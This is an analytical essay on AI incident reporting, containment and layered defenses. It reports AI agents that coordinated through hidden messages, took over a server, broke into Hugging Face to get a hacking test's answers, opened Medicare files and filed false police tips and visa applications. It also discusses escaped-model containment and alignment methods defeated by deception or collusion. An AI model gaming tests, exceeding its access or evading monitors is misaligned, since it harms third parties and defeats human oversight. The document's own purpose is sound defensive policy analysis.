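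Intelligence on foreign projects may become less reliable. In the past, American scientists could judge what a rival might invent from what they could do themselves. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who are affiliated with the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that this no longer works. For example, a team of half a dozen mathematicians might spend a million dollars to produce one promising idea for a new way to break codes. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At under a dollar each, the AI's ideas could be a million times less likely to work and still be as good value. A rival could therefore make a breakthrough without hiring the experts or running the large program that spies look for.

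They propose that the United States run such searches itself, at scale, to learn what is possible. This would give some warning of whole classes of threats, though not of what a particular country had found. The proposal would also bring money to the national laboratories, including their own.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026 because they were looking for the answers to a hacking test. The warning signs had begun two months earlier:

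| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents leave messages for one another on an internal OpenAI server, and some reach the internet. An internal team sees part of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a hacking test but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the server fails, staff find that agents had taken control of it. They take it offline |
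| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |

OpenAI's sensors worked reasonably well, since staff had seen something wrong at least three times before the break-in. The failure was in how people handled the alerts. After the 5 July alert, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Similarly, the radar in Hawaii worked in 1941, but the officer who took the report explained it away.

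Pausing a test is also an easier decision than launching missiles on a warning, where false alarms are likely to outnumber real attacks and nobody can undo a mistake. If a pause costs $50,000 and would prevent a break-in that costs $20 million, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 0.25 percent. On those numbers, staff should have stopped the test on 27 June even if they thought the alert was almost certainly harmless.

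Attribution took nine days from the start of the break-in. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. When the new alert came two days later, OpenAI's staff saw no connection. Then they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Each company had held half the evidence. Notification was faster. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next.

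Hugging Face did better at detection. It stopped the attack two days after noticing it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

Most of what is known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. It asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the alerts before the attack and the week it took to trace the attack.

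### Slower warnings

Other incidents in 2026 did less damage but took much longer to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In July a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it told those affected |
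|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Medicare | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn what its agent had done and another 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government. In Philadelphia, most of the delay was in detection, and the police criticized Anthropic for it. Another Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. None were processed, and Anthropic disclosed the episode in October.

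These cases suggest that a government can't rely on victims to raise the alarm, because they may not recognize a false tip or a few opened files as an AI incident. Only the developer has the records that show what its agent did.

The harm from a delay depends on what the AI system is doing. A single false tip does no more harm after two months than after two days. But if an escaped AI system doubled the number of computers it controlled every week, it would control about 2.4 times as many after nine days, the time it took to trace the Hugging Face attack. After 12 weeks, the time between the Medicare incident and the notice to Australia, it would control 4,096 times as many. None of the agents in these incidents is known to have spread like that.

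### Reporting to the US government

President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The force soon told developers to disclose incidents immediately. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of a system for reporting breaches, hacks and similar problems. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120-day period ends in mid-February 2027.

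The force's leaders said that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but no new law requires prompt reports, and the force's first formal meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026) reports that the force is expected to look for improvements under existing authorities. Senator Ed Markey has proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Johnson's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026).

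On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules or security measures. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable risk of one.

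A control incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. By this definition, the events inside OpenAI on 27 June and 5 July would probably have qualified, and a report on either date would have reached the government before the attack on Hugging Face. But the practices are voluntary, and a company would still have to recognize that an event was a control incident.

The definition could also cause delays. If an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, and the event isn't primarily a control incident. Investigators may need days to find out whether the agent was tricked, so companies should report the event before classifying it.

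Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed and when engineers knew, which is the evidence a prosecutor or plaintiff would want. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. It will coordinate AI-related prosecutions and lawsuits and serve as the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A company's lawyers would want to know whether a warning sent to the Super Intelligence Force could reach prosecutors.

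On 12 November, the task force discussed how banks, power companies and other critical businesses could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that a 2015 law protecting companies that share information about digital threats was due to expire in December. If it lapsed, companies would have less protection for sharing warnings while the government was asking them to share more.

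Better reporting is probably worth the money anyway. Gekker and colleagues ranked AI security projects by cost-effectiveness and placed incident response plans third and incident sharing sixth. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services.

### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also created a regular dialogue on AI risks, due to meet by November. The White House and China's State Council published nearly the same wording, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side.

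If an American AI system escaped and attacked a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think Washington had ordered it. A prompt message through the channel could prevent this dangerous mistake by explaining that nobody had ordered the attack. But a government that had ordered it would send the same message. The message would be more believable if it included technical details, such as which addresses and stolen passwords the system was using, so that Chinese engineers could check them against their own records. OpenAI and Hugging Face established the link between their investigations in much this way. Such details would also help engineers block the attack, but a government may hesitate to give a rival this much information about its most advanced AI.

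U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their own models. But as of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Staffing matters because a warning can be received without reaching the people who need it. In 1995, Norway told Russia about its research rocket, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

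A political crisis could also close the channel when it is needed most. China suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A dispute over Taiwan would make each government more suspicious of a strange cyberattack and might also stop them from talking about it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test messages, sent even when relations are bad, would be an easy first step. The two militaries held the first meeting of a separate working group on crisis communication on 2–3 November.

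Bessent said that Trump and Xi also agreed, at talks in Shenzhen that November, that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this.

### Keeping services running

Continuity plans are useful because they can work when every warning has failed. A water company that can open its valves by hand doesn't need to know whether a state, a criminal or an AI system disabled its computers. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the utilities restored it within hours, largely by sending crews to operate the switches by hand.

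The value of such a fallback is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose a utility has a 2 percent chance each year of losing its control computers, that an outage costs its region $50 million a day, and that manual operation would shorten the outage from ten days to one:

0.02 × 9 × $50 million = $9 million a year

Manual operation then justifies spending up to $9 million a year on training, spare equipment and staff. The utility might not pay for it, though, because its customers bear most of the $50 million loss.

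Utilities often lend one another repair crews after a storm, which works because a storm hits only some of them. An AI-driven attack could hit many utilities that use the same control software on the same day, and none would have crews to spare. Each would need enough of its own staff to keep at least hospitals and water pumps running.

The US government's AI Action Plan, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), calls for planning so that AI failures do little harm to critical services, and for adding AI incidents to existing emergency plans. These aims are sensible, but they leave open who would pay for the crews and spare parts.

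People responding to an attack also need a way to communicate outside the networks under attack. OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, where an intruder might be able to read the defenders' plans. A separate phone system, or radios for the most important offices, would avoid this risk. Officials would also need to agree on passwords in advance to confirm who is speaking, because AI can imitate a voice convincingly. A president's surviving successor must similarly prove their identity when giving orders.

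Defenders may also rely on AI companies. The Record reported that Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. Hugging Face instead used open models, which a company can run on its own computers. The filters are justified because a criminal might ask the same questions. Companies and utilities should therefore arrange emergency access before an attack or keep a model of their own.

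### Who can shut a system down

On 27 June the staff on call at OpenAI could apparently have had the test stopped, but they advised against it. A better rule would let any engineer on duty pause a test without asking permission, but let only senior leaders restart it. The German army made a similar choice when it let the commander on the spot order a counterattack. The October practices call for ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly, and for companies to resume work only when their leadership is satisfied that it is safe.

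Shutting down a model completely is harder than stopping one test. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model family behind most of the attack, but it later found another version still in use on computers it controlled, and shut that down on 29 July.

An escaped or stolen model could be running on computers that belong to many companies in several countries. Suppose copies are running at 50 hosting companies, and each has a 90 percent chance of finding and stopping its copy within a day. The chance that all 50 succeed is:

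0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

Containment requires every step to succeed, because one surviving copy can make more. Even if each step were 99 percent reliable, the chance of containment would be only about 61 percent. A government would need legal authority over domestic hosting companies and agreements with other governments before the emergency, because it could not negotiate such agreements in a day.

Shutdowns can also do harm. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that an organization that can't see how far an incident has spread may suspend much more than it needs to. If hospitals and tax offices use the same model, switching it off everywhere could cause the kind of disruption officials were trying to prevent. Officials should know in advance which services rely on each major model and how they would manage without it. A shutdown is easier to order when more services can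 run without AI.

Generous and colleagues propose more preparation for an AI system outside human control than most published plans do. They want the government to study such systems on a computer with no connection to outside networks, train dedicated response teams and put resources in place beforehand. They also worry that developers train AI on public discussions of how to detect and stop it, which they compare to giving an adversary the war plans. Keeping some plans offline would help, but total secrecy would leave hospitals, utilities and foreign governments unable to prepare. Officials could publish what everyone has to do and keep secret only the methods for finding and trapping a system.

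Generous and colleagues say all of this would need legislation, and note that the country has long been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never materialize. Fallout shelters faced that reluctance in the 1960s, even though they had the best return in the Pentagon's study. Manual controls and backup communications are easier to justify, because they also help after storms, equipment failures and ordinary cyberattacks.

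## Whether to spread or concentrate resources against a capable AI

A government or foundation with a limited budget has to decide whether to spread it across manual controls for utilities, secure data centers, tests of new models and research on how to train safer ones, or put most of it into one of these. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) examines that choice. Oscar Delaney, who also estimated the odds that MAIM would work, wrote it under his forum name after noticing that he had only ever heard people praise defense in depth.

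### The case for several defenses

Delaney begins with diminishing returns, which are the basis for the equal-return rule. They matter most when a funder has a lot of money relative to the size of the problem.

A funder has talent to use as well as money. Biosecurity can employ microbiologists, engineers and policy experts at the same time only if its work covers several layers. Different threats may also need different defenses. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might stop a terrorist from making a virus, but it can't stop a natural virus from spreading from animals to people.

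Two more arguments for spreading resources apply even to a single threat. Relying on one defense is risky because people are bad at proving that a real system is safe, and even software that experts have checked carefully can contain an undiscovered flaw. A weak layer can also slow an attack and give warning of it, as the German outposts did in 1917.

### When extra layers waste money

Delaney acknowledges that layers add little protection when they share a weakness. Some opponents are also strong enough to get through every layer. However many consumer firewalls and antivirus programs an office installed, a foreign intelligence service that knew of an unpublished software flaw would still get in. The office would do better to spend its money on one highly secure layer.

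Small budgets are another reason to concentrate. A funder who can pay for only one researcher will probably get more from a year's work on one defense than from a few weeks on each of ten. Defenses also differ in quality. Delaney suggests that early in the Covid pandemic, masks, distancing, contact tracing and lockdowns may have achieved less per dollar than faster vaccine testing and approval would have.

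Each added layer makes the system harder to understand, and the layers may interfere with one another in ways an attacker can exploit. Delaney would therefore rather have one strong argument that a superintelligent AI is safe, with steps that are easy to check, than many weaker ones. But he admits that such arguments are hard to find and even a good one may contain a mistake. He also worries that researchers will settle for minor defenses because the main problem, making a superintelligence do what people intend, seems too hard to attempt.

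One reader objected that safety engineers want a second barrier because even an excellent one can fail, and that they don't see a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one. Delaney answered that resources are limited, so a funder who pays for more barriers has less to spend on each.

He gives no figures for weighing these considerations, which is a common gap. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

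### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer one way to compare layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Let *c* be the chance that a danger gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience. The chance of extinction is:

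*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

The risk *p* is the product of *c*, *g* and *e*, so halving any one of them halves the risk. Suppose *c* is 10 percent, *g* is 50 percent and *e* is 20 percent, which makes *p* 1 percent. Cutting *c* by five percentage points lowers *p* to 0.5 percent, but cutting *g* by the same amount lowers *p* only to 0.9 percent. Planners should therefore spend where the money reduces a probability by the largest proportion, not by the most percentage points.

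Diminishing returns usually favor spending on all three layers, although Cotton-Barratt and his coauthors note that a small budget may run out before a second layer becomes a better use of money than the first. They would also skip a layer that is unlikely to work. A large asteroid impact, for example, would very likely cause a global catastrophe whatever anyone did next, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

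Their most extreme AI example, in which a system learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals, is a little like the asteroid. The damage grows in a few large steps, which leaves few chances to respond, and a system trying to kill everyone could anticipate the survivors' plans. If *g* and *e* are both close to 100 percent, halving them may be impossibly expensive, and most of the money should go to prevention. If criminals instead used a stolen model to attack hospitals, backup systems and repair crews would do a lot of good. The framework can therefore favor concentrating resources against one AI danger and spreading them against another.

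The three halvings are equally valuable only if extinction is all that matters. In the example above, halving *c* cuts the chance of any catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent, while halving *e* leaves it at 10 percent. A government that also cares about smaller disasters should spend more on prevention than the formula implies.

### How strong is the attacker?

Suppose a government can afford three cheap layers or one costly defense. Each cheap layer stops an ordinary attacker, such as a criminal gang, 80 percent of the time, but stops a strong one, such as a highly capable AI, only 10 percent of the time. The costly defense stops the ordinary attacker 95 percent of the time and the strong one 60 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and the layers fail independently against each type of attacker.

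The three layers let through 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, of ordinary attackers and 0.9³, or 73 percent, of strong ones. If *s* is the share of attackers who are strong, the layers are better when:

0.008 × (1 − *s*) + 0.729 × *s* < 0.05 × (1 − *s*) + 0.40 × *s*

This is true only while *s* is below about 11 percent.

| Share of attackers who are strong | Get past three cheap layers | Get past one costly defense |
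|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 5% |
| 5% | 4% | 7% |
| 11% | 9% | 9% |
| 25% | 19% | 14% |
| 100% | 73% | 40% |

Strong attackers may also do more harm once they get in. If each of their successes does ten times as much harm as an ordinary attacker's, the costly defense becomes the better choice when only 1.3 percent of attackers are strong.

Planners could easily miss this problem in tests. When 11 percent of attackers are strong, each cheap layer fails 28 percent of the time on average. A planner who multiplied the three averages would expect about 2 percent of attacks to succeed, but about 9 percent would. Although the layers have no component in common, they fail together because the attackers who beat one are the most likely to beat the others.

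*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) derives the general version of this result for systems that detect computer intruders. It concludes that engineers should measure each defense against each type of attack separately, and that the two best detectors may not make the best pair. Ideally, each layer is strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

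Suppose the government replaces one cheap layer with a specialized one that stops 60 percent of strong attackers but only 20 percent of ordinary ones. The three layers then let through 3.2 percent of ordinary attackers and 32 percent of strong ones, fewer of each than the costly defense does. However, the specialized layer might cost nearly as much as that defense.

The best division also depends on what the attacker wants. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) models a defender who divides a fixed budget among the routes through a computer network. If only one thing in the network is worth stealing, the defender should spend the whole budget on the narrowest boundary that every route to it must cross. If attackers also profit from what they reach on the way, the defender should spread the budget. In one example, half goes to a web server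 and half to the more valuable database behind it, because attackers could take over the web server at no cost if the whole budget went to the database.

If a thief wants only a model's weights, defenders have reason to concentrate their resources on one very secure boundary around them. An escaped AI might gain from passwords, money and rented computers in many places, and a single boundary would leave those outside it exposed.

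### Do alignment methods fail together?

Alignment methods are ways of training or designing AI so that it does not cause harm. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether several such methods would work as independent layers. They considered seven conditions under which a method might fail:

- **Cost:** developers won't accept the expense or the loss of performance.
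- **Capability jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves suddenly.
- **Deception:** early in training, AI starts pretending to share human goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate instead.
- **Emergent misalignment:** narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, causes bad behavior in unrelated areas.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
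- **Bad generalization:** AI behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

The table follows their discussion of seven methods.

| Method | How it works | Conditions it may withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer | Cost, collusion |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates answers using written principles | Cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable AI | Cost |
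| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides, and a person picks the winner | Deception |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | Cost, capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalization |
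| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then train a stronger AI on the results | Capability jumps, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation |

(They were unsure whether cost would defeat debate and whether collusion would defeat Scientist AI. Their summary table is also kinder to iterated amplification than their text, which says it may be prone to deception and collusion.)

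The first three methods are cheap and fit the way companies already train AI, but all three may fail under the same five conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is very risky. They want more research on methods that fail for different reasons, even if some are less reliable individually. They also suggest public funding for Scientist AI, which companies may avoid because it would probably perform worse than their current products.

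They are especially interested in combining debate with representation engineering, because at least one of the two may still work under every condition except bad generalization. But several conditions can occur at once, so an AI might defeat representation engineering by deceiving and debate by colluding. Also, no one has shown that debate works in a leading model.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned about each method instead of testing it, and their list of conditions doesn't show how likely each one is. They also left out monitoring, safety tests and regulation, which might catch what training misses. Their result is therefore a reason for caution about stacking similar training methods, but it applies less to a defense that also includes secure computers and people who can shut a system down.

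Measurements of AI errors support their concern. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice tests and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. These were ordinary tests of knowledge and programming, but a company that uses one AI to check another should expect the two to share some errors. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current safeguards do not reliably prevent harm, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

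### What is different from the Cold War

American companies build some of the AI systems that might one day escape American control, so the U.S. government can inspect or halt those projects by law. It had no such means of prevention against the Soviet missiles that American planners feared during the Cold War. For domestic projects, it also doesn't need the threat of sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on, although it still has to worry about foreign projects.

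Spending on defense can also strengthen the threat. Suppose a government pays an AI company to build software that protects power grids, and the work removes ten units of risk. If the company uses the money and experience to train a more dangerous model, which adds four units, the contract reduces risk by only six units overall. Cold War planners had to consider how the Soviet Union would respond to a new weapon, but they rarely had to consider whether the contractor building it might create a new threat.

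The danger can also change faster than the budget. Suppose that 2 percent of attackers are strong today and that the share doubles every six months. In the earlier example, three cheap layers would be the right purchase at first, but a two-year plan to buy them would be wrong after about 15 months, when the share passed 11 percent. New missiles could also surprise Cold War planners, but missiles took years to build, and planners could count the silos in satellite images.

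One answer is to wait for attacks and then move money to wherever they occur. Barth and colleagues proved that a defender who does this gradually can eventually do about as well as one who knew every weakness in advance and chose the best fixed plan. The proof assumes that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can move money without penalty. A company that faces credit card thieves may meet both conditions. A government preparing for an AI that could take over critical systems can't rule out a catastrophic attack, and it can't freely move money out of programs with long contracts.

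A reserve fund would still help with smaller incidents. For research, Dung and Mai similarly suggest keeping other training methods ready in case AI systems begin to resist being shut down. But the reserve can't replace defenses that take years to build.

Private companies also control much of the money and information. In 1964 Pentagon analysts could compare six programs using the military's own estimates, and the secretary of defense could ask for more of one and less of another. Nobody has that authority over the combined spending of governments and AI companies. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, developers often control key information, so officials may not know which defenses already exist.

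An AI company, like the utility that might not pay for manual operation, bears only part of the harm it could prevent. Suppose an escaped model would cost its developer $1 billion and everyone else $19 billion. A safeguard that lowers the chance of escape by one percentage point is worth $10 million to the company and $200 million to the country as a whole. If the safeguard costs $50 million, the company won't buy it unless the government pays for it or requires it.

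Competition affects which safeguards companies choose as well as how many. Human feedback makes a model more useful to customers, so companies would pay for it even if they cared nothing about catastrophes. Dung and Mai expect the methods that cost little or improve the product to fail together. Left to themselves, companies may therefore build several layers with the same weaknesses, and public money would do more good if spent on the methods that companies avoid.

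### Why some researchers still favor layers

Concentrating money makes sense only if there is a strong defense to buy. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a blog essay, argues that no single brilliant idea will make AI safe, and that developers will need layers of protection before and after they release a system. It also argues that we probably can't wait for an AI scientist to find the answer, because companies will probably be using powerful AI widely by the time such a scientist exists. This is a good argument for spreading money across research, where nobody knows which approach will work. It is a weaker argument for spreading money on model security, because engineers already know how to make a computer network much harder to enter.

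Supporters also think defenders can make layers less alike. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) says that combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring strengthens protection, and that developers are adopting this approach. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would go further and divide safeguards among different mechanisms, models and organizations. *SAGE* (2026) recommends using different suppliers and training data for each layer. These measures cost more than buying several products from one company. They directly address failures that layers share, but help less against an attacker who is too strong for every layer.

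*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* acknowledges that a hostile AI might need to win in only one area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, to take over, but it still describes layered defense as the most promising approach. If winning in one area is enough, however, the defense is only as strong as its weakest area, so money should go first to the least protected one.

The best reply may be that weak layers can warn of an attack they can't stop. Suppose each of the three cheap layers stops only 10 percent of strong attackers but has an independent 50 percent chance of noticing one. The chance that at least one layer raises an alarm is:

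1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

One costly defense with the same 50 percent chance of detecting an attack would miss half of these attackers. If staff can shut down the threatened system within minutes, the cheap layers could be the better purchase even when most attackers are strong. But they are only better if someone acts on the alarm, and OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.
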